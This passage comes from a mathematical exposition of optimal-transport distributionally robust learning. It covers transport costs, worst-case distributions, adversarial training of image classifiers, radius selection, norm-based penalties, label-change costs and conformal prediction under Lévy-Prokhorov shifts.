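| Distance up to 8, infinite beyond | 8(β − λ) if λ < β, otherwise 0 | rβ if r ≤ 8, otherwise 8β |

The cost in the third row isn't symmetric. The cost in the last row is the limit on brightness changes from earlier, and it violates the triangle inequality whatever root we take. The dual is exact for both costs.

### The cost must grow as fast as the loss

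Now let ℓ(z) = z² with distance as the cost. For every λ, z² − λ|z − ẑ| grows without limit as z moves away, so the worst case is infinite for every positive radius. For example, if the whole sample is at 0, the adversary can move a small share ε of the probability to r/ε at a transport cost of r. The expected loss is then ε(r/ε)² = r²/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. The same sample shows why the duality formula requires r > 0. At r = 0, the true worst case is zero, but the dual value is infinite.

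Under Blanchet and Murthy's general condition, the worst case is infinite if the ratio ℓ(z)/(1 + c(z, ẑ)) has no upper bound over z for a set of starting points ẑ with positive probability. The converse also holds for a finite sample. If ℓ(z) ≤ K(1 + c(z, ẑ_i)) for some K ≥ 0 and every training point ẑ_i, setting λ = K in the dual shows that the worst case is at most K(r + 1).

Squared distance is therefore enough for the squared loss. For λ > 1, the supremum of z² − λ(z − ẑ)² is ẑ²λ/(λ − 1). If m² is the average of the squared training points, minimising over λ gives a worst case of

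(m + √r)²

With m = 2 and r = 0.25, the worst case is 6.25, compared with an average training loss of 4.

Checking the metric axioms doesn't help in choosing a transport cost. With the squared loss, squared distance gives a finite worst case even though it violates the triangle inequality, and distance, which is a metric, gives an infinite one. The growth condition only matters for distant points, so if the loss is bounded on the set of possible data points, the worst case is finite for every transport cost.

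### What the worst distribution looks like

The dual also shows how to build a worst-case distribution, if one exists. The probability at each training point ẑ_i moves only to points z that maximise ℓ(z) − λc(z, ẑ_i), where λ is the optimal dual multiplier. If λ is positive, the total transport cost equals r. If λ is zero, r is large enough for all the probability to move to the highest loss available from each training point.

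For example, suppose a machine fails when z reaches 10, and let the loss be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The training points are 4, 7 and 9, each with probability 1/3, the cost is distance, and r = 1. Moving all the probability at 9 to 10 costs 1/3, which leaves 2/3 of the budget. Moving all the probability at 7 would cost 1, so the adversary can move only two thirds of it. The worst-case failure probability is therefore 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9. The dual gives the same value at λ = 1/3, since 1/3 + (1/3)(1 − 1/3) = 5/9. Blanchet and Murthy show that, in general, the adversary moves the points that can reach the event at a cost below 1/λ, leaves points with a higher cost in place, and may split the probability of points whose cost is exactly 1/λ.

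If a worst-case distribution exists for n training points, then some worst-case distribution has at most n + 1 points. When the possible data points form a finite set, this follows from linear programming. The adversary's problem has one constraint for each training point and one for the budget, and some optimal plan uses no more routes than there are constraints, so it splits the probability of at most one training point. Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026), in *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, trace how earlier researchers lowered the general bound from n + 3 to n + 2 and then to n + 1. They also show how to compute such a distribution efficiently by working out how much of the budget to give each training point. Their method covers losses that are the maximum of finitely many concave functions, and costs that are convex in the destination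 and at least as large as a power of a norm distance. They do not assume that the cost is symmetric or satisfies the triangle inequality.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017) point out in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric* that sometimes no distribution attains the worst case. Suppose the sample is at 0, the cost is distance, and the loss is z − 1 for z above 1 and zero elsewhere. Moving a share ε of the probability to r/ε gives an expected loss of r − ε, as long as r/ε is above 1. The supremum is r, but the adversary can only approach it, by moving a smaller and smaller share farther away. Chen and colleagues rule this out by making the cost grow faster than the loss. Their losses grow at most linearly, so distance raised to any power above 1 is enough.

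### The inner maximisation as a search for adversarial examples

For an image classifier, the inner maximisation searches for an altered image z that has a high loss and a low transport cost from the training image ẑ. Such images are called adversarial examples. Adversarial training finds them for a batch of training images, updates θ to lower the loss on them, and repeats. As in the spam example, assigning an infinite transport cost to changing a label keeps the labels fixed.

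Many adversarial training methods let every image change by at most the same amount δ. This corresponds to a cost that is zero for changes up to δ and infinite for larger ones. For any λ, the supremum at each image is then the highest loss within δ of it. The best λ is therefore zero, so the radius r has no effect, and the robust loss is the average of these highest losses. With labels held fixed, this is the worst case over a W_∞ ball of radius δ.

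Birrell and Shen study softer versions, in which changes up to δ carry no penalty and larger changes carry an increasing one. The adversary goes past δ only when a nearby image is damaging enough to outweigh the penalty. They cite earlier experiments in which this improved robustness.

The search is difficult. Most methods start at the training image and follow the gradient of ℓ(z) − λ‖z − ẑ‖² uphill. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most M per unit of distance, any λ above M/2 makes the objective strongly concave, because the curvature of the penalty outweighs that of the loss, and gradient ascent then finds the best alteration. But for neural networks, M is usually huge and hard to compute. Such a large λ would also keep the altered images so close to the originals that training would add little robustness. In practice, λ is much smaller, so the search can stop at a local maximum.

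Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, show that these separate searches can also waste transport cost. They consider an adversary that maximises the expected loss minus λ times the squared W_2 distance from the sample. In one of their examples, λ = 3 and the searches end as follows:

| Training point | Where its search ends | Squared distance | Squared distance to the other end point |
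|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (2.17, 1.98) | 11.0 | 17.8 |
| (1, −1) | (−3.96, −2.00) | 25.6 | 10.2 |

Swapping the two destinations leaves the adversarial distribution, and so the expected loss, unchanged, but lowers the average transport cost from 18.3 to 14.0. The difference of 4.3 is the Monge gap, which is how much a plan's cost exceeds the lowest cost of reaching the same distribution. The adversary's objective is therefore below its maximum by at least λ times the gap, or about 12.9 here. Gradient ascent with small enough steps never produces such crossings in one dimension, but it can in two.

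The paper proposes two remedies. The first is multi-start particle ascent, in which every training point in a batch switches, after each round of local search, to whichever end point in the batch is best for it, and the search resumes from there. The second replaces the separate searches with one neural network that maps every training point to its altered version. The network computes the gradient of a convex function, so its map has no Monge gap under squared Euclidean cost.

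Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. The attacks could change each image by at most 0.5 in Euclidean distance. The corruptions include noise, blur and weather effects. The new photographs come from CIFAR-10.1, an independently collected test set.

| Training method | Original | Attacked | Corrupted | New photographs | Training time (s) |
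|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1 | 0.2 | 81.9 | 87.1 | not given |
| Fixed limit | 90.1 | 50.3 | 79.9 | 80.3 | 659 |
| Separate local searches | 90.1 | 48.9 | 79.2 | 80.3 | 1,320 |
| Shared end points | 91.4 | 54.5 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 3,612 |
| Convex network | 91.4 | 57.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 4,037 |

The convex network scores almost nine points higher under attack than separate searches but takes three times as long to train. Both methods also beat ordinary training on corrupted images, mainly because they do better when the corruption is severe. On the new photographs, however, ordinary training is more than four points ahead. This shift doesn't resemble the small, deliberate alterations that the robust methods train against.

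A small Monge gap does not by itself make an adversary strong, since leaving every image unchanged gives a gap of zero. In the same experiments, a competing method had seven times the gap of the separate searches but scored slightly higher under attack, at 50.4%. The paper also tested controllers that balance a pole on a moving cart. The controller trained with the convex network kept the pole up longest in every test, including those with heavier and shorter poles than any in training. The shared-search method came second.

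The idea of swapping destinations to reduce transport cost applies to any cost function, but the convex network's guarantee relies on squared Euclidean distance.

### Splitting the distance to the deployment distribution

None of these results needed the discrepancy to be a metric. The metric axioms become useful when we ask whether the ball contains the distribution that the model will meet in use. Let P be the source of the sample and Q the deployment distribution. The triangle inequality gives

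W_ρ(Q, P̂) ≤ W_ρ(Q, P) + W_ρ(P, P̂)

The learner can therefore estimate the real shift and the sampling error separately and add them to get a radius for W_ρ. If the shift is at most 0.2 and the sampling error at most 0.1, a W_ρ ball of radius 0.3 contains Q.

Adding the discrepancies before taking the root can give too small a radius. At order 2, the discrepancies in this example are 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.05, but the discrepancy between Q and P̂ can be as large as 0.3² = 0.09. The relaxed triangle inequality from earlier, which has a factor of 2 for squared distance, takes this form for c = d^ρ:

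OT_c(Q, P̂) ≤ 2^(ρ−1) (OT_c(Q, P) + OT_c(P, P̂))

It follows from (a + b)^ρ ≤ 2^(ρ−1)(a^ρ + b^ρ), applied to the two legs of every route in a glued plan. In the example, it gives a radius of 0.10, slightly more than the 0.09 we get by adding the roots and squaring.

The relaxed inequality also holds, with an extra factor of b/a, for any cost c that always lies between a·d^ρ and b·d^ρ, where d is a metric and a and b are positive constants. It fails for the limit on brightness changes because two permitted moves can add up to a forbidden one.

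Even when the triangle inequality holds, it gives no useful bound if one of the distances being added is infinite. For example, if a spam filter's transport cost is infinite for changing a label, no ball of finite radius around the sample contains the source unless the two have exactly the same share of spam.

The dual gives another way to deal with sampling error, which avoids the distance between P and P̂ altogether. Write φ_λ(ẑ) for the supremum of ℓ(z) − λc(z, ẑ) over z. The worst case around the source is the minimum of λr + E_P[φ_λ(Ẑ)] over λ, and the worst case around the sample is the same expression with P̂ in place of P. The two therefore differ by at most the largest gap, over λ, between the expectation of φ_λ and its sample average. If OT_c(Q, P) ≤ r, then

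E_Q[ℓ(Z)] ≤ (worst case around P̂) + (largest gap)

The radius now has to cover only the real shift. The gap is between ordinary averages, which typically differ by order n^(−1/2), rather than between distributions in a high-dimensional space. The argument doesn't need the triangle inequality, and it works for the spam filter as long as the deployment data have the same proportion of spam as the source.

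Birrell and Shen prove a bound of this kind for the whole training problem. They assume that the loss lies between 0 and B and doesn't change too fast with the features. The minimum robust loss computed from the sample then exceeds the one for the source by 2D_n + ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²/B²), and the same bound applies to falling short by that much. D_n measures how flexible the model is and, under suitable conditions, shrinks as the sample grows. With B = 1, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, the probability is at most about 0.0003. According to the paper, earlier results covered only Wasserstein distances. Theirs also covers costs that allow free moves up to δ, which are not powers of a metric.

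### The direction of transport

If the cost function is symmetric, the transport cost from the sample to the deployment distribution is the same as the cost in reverse. Otherwise, we have to keep track of the direction.

Suppose upward moves cost twice their length, downward moves cost their length, and all the training data are at 0. The ball of radius 1 then contains the point masses at locations from −1 to 1/2. Swapping the arguments of the cost function by mistake changes this range to −1/2 to 1. For the loss βz with β > 0 and a ball of radius r, the mistake doubles the amount that the worst case adds to the training loss, from rβ/2 to rβ.

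Asymmetry can be an advantage when the learner knows that shifts in one direction are more likely. This cost still satisfies the triangle inequality when the directions are kept consistent, so the distance from the sample to deployment is at most the distance from the sample to the source plus the distance from the source to deployment. But a bound on the sampling error is only useful here if it applies to transport from the sample to the source, rather than from the source to the sample.

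### Letting the radius shrink

If the source distribution has a finite moment of order ρ, the sample's W_ρ distance from it tends to zero as the sample grows. If the radius also tends to zero, every distribution in the ball approaches the source, by the triangle inequality. Kuhn and colleagues note that the robust problem then eventually reduces to the ordinary one under the source distribution.

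This relies on the discrepancy being zero only between identical distributions. If the cost doesn't depend on one of the features, as with some Mahalanobis distances, even a ball of radius zero contains distributions far from the sample. If the loss is also linear in that feature with a non-zero coefficient, the worst case is infinite at every radius.

We can avoid this without requiring a metric. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, consider costs that satisfy c(z, ẑ) ≥ μ‖z − ẑ‖² for some μ > 0. If a function h changes by at most L per unit of distance, then for any two distributions

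|E_P[h(Z)] − E_Q[h(Z)]| ≤ L √(OT_c(P, Q)/μ)

For any coupling of P and Q, the difference between the expectations is at most L times the average distance moved. By Jensen's inequality, that average is at most the square root of the average squared distance, which is at most the square root of the coupling's cost divided by μ. Choosing the coupling with the lowest cost completes the proof. The proof doesn't require the cost to be symmetric or to satisfy the triangle inequality.

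The linear example shows that this bound can't be improved in general. With squared distance, μ = 1 and L = |β|, so the bound on the increase is √r|β|, which the adversary achieved. The bound also implies that, for every loss with a limited slope, the worst case approaches the average training loss as r tends to zero.

Villuendas and colleagues use the bound to see how ordinary training copes with a shift. They assume a finite set of K possible decisions and losses between −B and B. If the deployment distribution has a discrepancy of at most r from the source, then with probability at least 1 − α the expected loss of the trained decision exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

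2B √(2 log(2K/α)/n) + 2L √(r/μ)

With B = 1, K = 1,000, α = 0.05 and n = 10,000, the first term is about 0.09. With L = μ = 1 and r = 0.01, the second is 0.2. More data would reduce the first term but not the second.

Shrinking the radius is a sensible way to limit overfitting when the source and deployment distributions are the same. If the distribution shifts, the ball eventually becomes too small to contain the deployment distribution. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most existing guarantees require a vanishing radius, so these guarantees address overfitting but not shifts of a fixed size.

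### Choosing the radius

One approach is to make the ball large enough to contain the source with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that, with at least that probability, the minimum worst-case loss is then an upper bound on the trained model's expected loss on new data from the source. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) chooses its radius this way for control problems.

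This guarantee doesn't depend on the loss function, so it applies widely but is often far too conservative. In high dimension k, the radius for W_ρ shrinks only like n^(−1/k), a rate that *Concave Certificates* (2026) also uses for deep networks. Blanchet and colleagues object that such a radius ignores the learner's decision problem.

Their alternative, which gave the smaller radius for linear regression earlier, is to cover the optimal parameter instead of the source. For each candidate θ, they compute the least discrepancy between the sample and any distribution under which θ is optimal. When the loss is convex and differentiable in θ, optimality usually means the expected gradient of the loss is zero. They then choose r so that the least discrepancy for the true optimal parameter is at most r with the desired probability.

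We can work this out by hand for estimating a mean. Let ℓ(θ, z) = (z − θ)², so θ is optimal exactly when the distribution has mean θ. With squared distance as the cost, the minimum cost of giving the sample a mean of θ is (θ − z̄)², where z̄ is the sample mean, and shifting every point by the same amount achieves it. At the true mean, this cost is the squared error of z̄. If the data have standard deviation s, the 95% radius is about (1.96 s)²/n for large samples. For s = 1 and n = 100 this is 0.038, which is a W_2 radius of 0.196. The parameters that are optimal for some distribution in the ball are those within 0.196 of the sample mean, which is the usual 95% confidence interval.

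The method also works for costs that aren't powers of a metric, because it only requires the minimum cost of transporting the sample to a set of distributions. But it protects the parameter only against sampling error, because the calculation doesn't include a different deployment distribution.

In practice, the most popular way to choose the radius is cross-validation, which trains with several radii and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. It requires no theory about the cost. However, Blanchet and colleagues warn that common forms of it may fail to identify the best decision even with unlimited data, and that it's unclear whether the usual five folds are adequate. The held-out examples also normally come from the same source as the rest of the sample, so the held-out score reflects how well a radius reduces overfitting, but not how well it protects against a shift absent from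 the data. Held-out data from the deployment environment would solve this, if available.

If the learner knows roughly how large the shift will be, it can set the radius accordingly. Li and colleagues study this for the W_1 distance and losses with slope at most L. Let s be the W_1 distance between the source and deployment distributions. Their bound on the excess loss in deployment has two terms that depend on r:

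L max(0, s − r) + Λ_r

The first term is L times the distance from the deployment distribution to the ball of radius r around the source. This distance is max(0, s − r), because some mixture of the two distributions lies in the ball at that distance from the deployment distribution, and the triangle inequality rules out a closer member. The second term, Λ_r, is the most that the adversary can raise the expected loss within the ball when the learner uses the best parameter for the source. If the loss at that parameter has slope at most L₀, then Λ_r is at most L₀r.

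Suppose L = 5, L₀ = 2 and s = 0.3. Without robustness, the two terms add up to 1.5. With r = 0.3, the first term vanishes and the second is at most 0.6. A larger radius can only increase the total, so r = s is the best choice in this bound. If L₀ were as large as L, the formula might show no gain from robustness. The remaining terms don't depend on r. They are a statistical error of order n^(−1/2), which the radius doesn't have to cover, and the difference between the lowest achievable losses in the two environments.

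The learner may instead know the direction of the shift but not its size, for example that demand for a product will rise. Li and colleagues compare the transport ball with robust satisficing, which has no radius. The learner sets an acceptable expected loss, and the method minimises how much the expected loss can exceed that level per unit of distance from the sample. Their analysis favours the ball when the learner knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can have the better guarantee when the learner knows the direction but greatly underestimates the size.

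## How the cost function decides which shifts are covered

The radius limits the transport cost of the shifts the adversary can choose, and the cost function determines how much each change to the data counts toward that limit. Changing the cost function at a fixed radius therefore changes which shifts the learner guards against. For linear models we can work out the effect exactly, because the worst-case loss often reduces to the training loss plus a penalty on the weights.

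### Raising a price shrinks the ball

If every move from the training sample into a region costs at least C per unit of probability, putting a share p of the probability there costs at least pC. A distribution in a ball of radius r can therefore have at most r/C of its probability in that region. For r = 0.1, this limit is 10% when C = 1, 1% when C = 10, and zero when C is infinite.

A high but finite transport cost limits how often an event can occur without ruling it out. In *Distributional Uncertainty Propagation via Optimal Transport*, Aolaritei, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022) use such limits to model rare, extreme events.

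The adversary uses its transport budget on the moves that raise the loss most per unit of cost. It therefore ignores low-cost moves that leave the loss unchanged, and it may use the whole budget on one high-cost move that raises the loss a lot.

Aolaritei and colleagues also note that raising the cost of any move can only shrink the ambiguity set or leave it unchanged. If c₁ ≤ c₂ for every pair of points, then every transport plan costs at least as much under c₂ as under c₁, and so does the cheapest plan. Any distribution within radius r under c₂ is therefore within radius r under c₁, so the worst-case loss at each θ is no higher under c₂. When the set shrinks, the learner is less cautious, but its guarantee covers fewer distributions.

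Doubling every transport cost has the same effect as halving the radius, so only relative costs affect the shape of the ball. A change of units can alter them by accident. Recording one feature in millimetres instead of metres makes its differences, and therefore the cost of moving it under a norm, 1,000 times as large. This is a good reason to standardise the features before choosing a norm.

### Logistic regression with fixed labels

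A logistic regression model for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, has a weight vector β and gives an input x the score βᵀx. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m = yβᵀx is positive when the score has the same sign as y. Let the cost of moving x to x′ be an unsquared norm ‖x − x′‖ if the label stays the same, and infinite if it changes.

The dual norm of β is the largest change in the score per unit of movement:

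‖β‖_* = max { βᵀΔ : ‖Δ‖ ≤ 1 }

Moving an input by a distance t lowers its margin by at most t‖β‖_*. The slope of the loss as a function of the margin lies between −1 and 0, so the loss rises by at most that amount. A transport plan that moves inputs by an average distance of at most r therefore raises the average loss by at most r‖β‖_*. This is a case of the bound Kuhn and colleagues give for any loss with a limited slope.

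The adversary can get as close to this bound as it likes. Take a training example with margin m, and move a small share ε of the total probability from it by a distance r/ε in the worst direction. The new margin is m − r‖β‖_*/ε. Since log(1 + exp(−m)) is always greater than −m, the average loss rises by more than

r‖β‖_* − ε (m + log(1 + exp(−m)))

and the second term vanishes as ε shrinks. The worst case is therefore exactly

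(1/n) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i βᵀx_i)) + r‖β‖_*

*Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) showed that the robust problem includes this regularised form as a special case. Statisticians already used such penalties to limit overfitting, and here the coefficient of the penalty is the radius of the ball. According to Kuhn and colleagues, similar exact results hold for many other linear prediction models, including some with non-convex losses.

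The proof also shows that the penalty represents a shift in which a tiny share of the data moves extremely far. No single distribution attains the worst case unless β is zero. If the features are bounded, as pixel values are, such moves may be impossible, and the formula is then only an upper bound. The intercept carries no penalty because it is the weight of a constant feature, which the adversary can't change.

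### The square-root form for squared loss

For linear regression, let the loss be the squared residual (y − βᵀx)² and the cost be the squared norm ‖x − x′‖², again with y fixed. Let R be the root mean square of the training residuals e_i = y_i − βᵀx_i.

Moving an input by a distance t can increase the size of its residual from |e_i| to at most |e_i| + t‖β‖_*. By Minkowski's inequality, the root mean square of the new residuals is at most R plus ‖β‖_* times the root mean square of the distances. The budget limits the mean squared distance to r, so

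(worst-case mean squared error)^(1/2) ≤ R + √r ‖β‖_*

The adversary attains this bound by moving example i a distance √r |e_i|/R in the direction that increases its residual fastest. These moves have a mean squared length of r, and every residual grows by the same factor. If R = 0, moving every example by √r does the job. So the bound is an equality, and since taking a square root doesn't change which β is best, the robust learner minimises

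√( (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − βᵀx_i)² ) + √r ‖β‖_*

With R = 1, ‖β‖_* = 2 and r = 0.01, the square root of the worst-case mean squared error is 1.2, so the error can rise from 1 to 1.44.

Here the adversary moves every example that the model doesn't fit perfectly, and moves the worst-fitted ones farthest. In logistic regression, it instead moves a tiny share of the data a long way.

### The Mahalanobis penalty

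A Mahalanobis cost makes some directions more expensive than others. Let Λ be a positive definite matrix, and measure a move Δ by ‖Δ‖_Λ = √(ΔᵀΛΔ). To find the dual norm, substitute u = Λ^(1/2)Δ. The score then changes by βᵀΛ^(−1/2)u, and u can be any vector with Euclidean length at most 1. The maximum is the Euclidean length of Λ^(−1/2)β:

‖β‖_* = √(βᵀΛ⁻¹β)

If Λ is diagonal, this is √(Σ_j β_j²/Λ_jj). A small Λ_jj makes feature j easy to move and puts a heavy penalty on its weight β_j. As Λ_jj approaches zero, the penalty on any non-zero β_j grows without limit, which pushes the learner to drop the feature. Blanchet and colleagues connect this with adaptive regularisation, in which statisticians penalise each weight differently and often choose a very small Λ_jj for features with little explanatory power.

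Blanchet and colleagues' theorem gives the Mahalanobis penalty for both linear and logistic regression. They print the squared cost ‖x − x′‖_Λ² for both, but their proof for logistic regression uses the unsquared norm, and the logistic penalty r‖β‖_* is correct only for the unsquared cost.

Suppose the training data is a single example with a margin of zero, and ‖β‖_* = 1. The loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Under the squared cost, the adversary does best by moving all the probability a distance √r, which raises the loss to log(1 + exp(√r)).

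| Radius r on the squared cost | Actual increase in the loss | Increase according to r‖β‖_* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.051 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.43 | 4 |

At small radii, the printed formula underestimates the worst case, so a learner who relied on it would have less protection than expected.

### The same weights under five costs

Suppose a model with two features has weights β = (2, 1). The table gives the dual norm of β for five ways of measuring the length of a move Δ = (Δ₁, Δ₂). The dual norm is the penalty per unit of radius, where the radius is r for logistic regression with the unsquared cost and √r for squared loss with the squared cost. The third column shows the move of length 1 that raises the score most.

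| Length of a move | Penalty per unit radius | Most effective move of length 1 | Length of a move that raises both features by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1: \|Δ₁\| + \|Δ₂\| | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| ℓ2: √(Δ₁² + Δ₂²) | 2.24 | (0.89, 0.45) | 1.41 |
| ℓ∞: the larger of \|Δ₁\| and \|Δ₂\| | 3 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Mahalanobis, Λ = diag(4, 1) | 1.41 | (0.35, 0.71) | 2.24 |
| ℓ2 with the first feature frozen | 1 | (0, 1) | infinite |

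Under ℓ1, the cost adds up the changes to different features, so the adversary changes only the feature with the largest weight. The worst shift looks like one badly faulty sensor. The penalty depends only on the largest weight, which encourages the learner to spread its reliance over several features that carry similar information.

Under ℓ∞, the cost depends only on the largest change to any feature, so once the adversary has changed one feature, it can change all the others by the same amount without raising the cost. This suits drift that affects every measurement at once. The penalty is the sum of the weights' absolute values, known as the lasso penalty, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero.

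The ℓ2 norm lies between these two and treats all directions alike. A change to a single feature has the same length under all three norms, so they differ only when several features change together. If 100 features each drift by 0.1, the move has length 10 under ℓ1, 1 under ℓ2 and 0.1 under ℓ∞. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.5, only the ℓ∞ ball is sure to contain this drift.

The Mahalanobis cost in the table doubles the length of any change to the first feature, which makes sense if that feature comes from a more reliable instrument. The ball still covers errors in the first feature, but only up to half as large as those it covers in the second. Freezing the first feature removes its weight from the penalty. The learner can then rely on that feature to any degree without penalty, but it has no guarantee if the feature drifts after deployment.

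For every move, the ℓ∞ length is at most the ℓ2 length, which is at most the ℓ1 length. Among the ambiguity sets, the ℓ1 ball therefore lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, and the penalties rise in the same order, from 2 to 2.24 to 3. Some pairs of costs have no such order. Raising only the first feature by 1 has a lower cost under ℓ1 than under Mahalanobis, but the move (1, 3) has a higher cost under ℓ1, at 4 compared with about 3.61. Neither of these two balls contains the other, even though the Mahalanobis penalty is lower for these weights.

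*Distributionally Robust Learning* suggests choosing the norm based on what one believes about the model. It recommends ℓ∞ if few features matter and ℓ2 if most do. For features that come in groups, it takes the ℓ2 length of the change within each group, divides it by the square root of the group's size, and uses the largest result as the cost. The dual norm then adds up the ℓ2 lengths of the groups' weights, each multiplied by the square root of the group's size, which encourages the learner to drop whole groups. However, a norm that suits the model may not suit the expected shift. A learner who picks ℓ∞ to get a sparse model also has to guard against simultaneous drift in every feature, whether or not such drift is likely.

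### A price for changing labels

An infinite cost for changing a label makes sense when the labels are reliable and only the inputs can shift, as when spammers reword messages to get past a filter. But if a mail provider decides to count newsletters as spam, the share of spam rises even though the emails are the same. The new distribution is then infinitely far from the training data, so no ball of finite radius around the training data contains it.

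Even with labels fixed, a transport plan can reproduce some changes in the relation between inputs and labels by moving features. Suppose 10% of the emails are newsletters, which change from legitimate to spam, and another 10% are coupons, which change from spam to legitimate. The share of spam stays the same, so a plan can produce this change by turning legitimate newsletters into legitimate coupons and spam coupons into spam newsletters. If the two kinds of email are a distance of 5 apart, this costs 0.2 × 5 = 1. The cost depends on how different the emails look, not on how likely the provider is to change its rules.

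A finite price κ deals with this more directly:

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ + κ if the label changes, and ‖x − x′‖ if it doesn't

At κ = 0.5, relabelling the newsletters and coupons costs only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. With a budget of r, the adversary can flip at most a fraction r/κ of the labels. A rule change that affects a larger fraction lies outside the ball, unless moving features can reproduce enough of the change at a lower cost.

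For logistic regression we can see which labels the adversary would change. Flipping a label turns the margin m into −m, and since log(1 + exp(m)) = m + log(1 + exp(−m)), the loss rises by exactly m. Using the general dual, the worst case is the minimum, over all λ ≥ ‖β‖_*, of

λr + (1/n) Σ_i [ log(1 + exp(−m_i)) + max(0, m_i − κλ) ]

The last term is positive only for examples with a margin above κλ, the ones the model classifies correctly with the most confidence. Suppose every margin is 5, ‖β‖_* = 1 and r = 0.1. At κ = 2, the adversary flips 5% of the labels and raises the average loss by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, whereas moving features could raise it by only 0.1. At κ = 10, flipping a label gains 0.5 per unit of transport cost, compared with 1 for moving features, so the adversary leaves the labels alone. A small κ therefore discourages very large margins.

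If κ is infinite, the last term disappears and the problem is again regularised logistic regression. *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2019) interprets κ as the reliability of the labels, so κ is infinite when the labels contain no errors. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) likewise sets κ to infinity when mislabelling is not a concern.

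Papers define κ differently, which can change the cost of flipping a label by a factor of two. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) defines the label cost as κ|y − y′|, which is 2κ when a label flips between −1 and 1, but its convex program uses κ. The 2019 framework uses (κ/2)|y − y′|, which gives κ.

Hernandez, Ibrahim and Gebraeel (2026), in *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification*, use a finite label cost to diagnose faults in industrial machines, where sensors are noisy and different sites label the same fault differently. Their cost function assigns the same cost κ to any wrong label, so it covers occasional mislabelling of every kind but doesn't distinguish between confusing two similar faults and confusing two very different ones. Setting a separate cost for each pair of labels would make that distinction.

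A finite cost for changing labels also matters when the outcome itself is the quantity of interest. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Kimura and Tamano, 2026) studies clinical trials that add patients from an earlier trial to the current one. For outcomes coded 0 and 1, its cost is the distance between the patients' characteristics plus the difference between their outcomes. If the current trial has a response rate of μ, the highest rate in a ball of radius r is the smaller of μ + r and 1, which is reached by changing only outcomes. With a response rate of 30% and a radius of 0.1, the earlier trial's rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. If outcomes could not change, the ball would contain only distributions with a rate of exactly 30%, and would exclude the differences in response rate between trials that concern the trial's designers.

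### Rare jumps and free small moves

The 0-1 cost is 1 for any move, regardless of distance, so a share r of the probability can move anywhere. This gives the total variation ball, which suits a shift that adds a small group of cases unlike anything in the sample, such as when 2% of images come from a broken camera.

If the loss has a maximum M, the adversary takes a share r of the probability from the training examples with the lowest losses and moves it to a point with loss M. For example, if four training examples have losses of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, with M = 1 and r = 0.25, the adversary replaces the loss of 0 with 1, and the average rises from 0.4 to 0.65. If M is the same for every θ, the learner in effect minimises the average loss over the hardest 1 − r of the training data. If the loss is unbounded, as in logistic regression with unlimited features and non-zero weights, the worst case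 is infinite for every r > 0.

The 0-1 cost ignores distance, so it does not cover small changes to every example, such as the slight brightening of every image after a scanner is recalibrated.

The threshold cost behind the Lévy-Prokhorov ball is 0 for moves of length up to ε and 1 for longer moves. The table gives the discrepancy for three shifts when all the data start at 0 and ε = 0.1.

| Shift | Distance | 0-1 cost | Threshold cost |
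|---|---|---|---|
| Everything moves 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| 2% moves 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Everything moves 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

With a threshold cost and a radius of 0.05, the ball contains the shifts in the top two rows. It does not contain a moderate change to every point, as in the bottom row, but a ball with a distance cost and a radius of 0.2 would.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that every distribution in such a ball results from two steps. Each data point first moves by at most ε, and then at most a fraction r of the points move any distance. The steps can depend on each other, so the adversary can choose which points to send away. The Lévy-Prokhorov distance uses the same number for ε and r, but using two numbers lets a learner set the size of the small errors and the frequency of the large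 ones separately.

One application is conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one. Each candidate answer gets a score for how badly it fits, and the set contains every answer whose score is below a threshold. Choosing the threshold from held-out data ensures that the set contains the right answer with a desired probability, such as 90%, as long as the data don't shift.

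Suppose the right answer's score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.9. Now let the scores shift with ε = 0.02 and r = 0.05. In the worst case, every score rises by 0.02 and a further 5% of the answers that would have been covered get arbitrarily high scores. Coverage falls to 0.9 − 0.02 − 0.05 = 83%. The general formula for the worst-case coverage at threshold q is

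F(q − ε) − r

where F(s) is the original probability of a score of at most s. To restore 90% coverage, the threshold has to rise to 0.97. If r exceeds 10%, no finite threshold is enough, because more than a tenth of the scores could be arbitrarily high.

These formulas concern shifts in the scores. If the inputs shift instead, and the score changes by at most k per unit of input movement, then moving an input by up to ε changes its score by at most kε. The share r stays the same.

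### Distances between features

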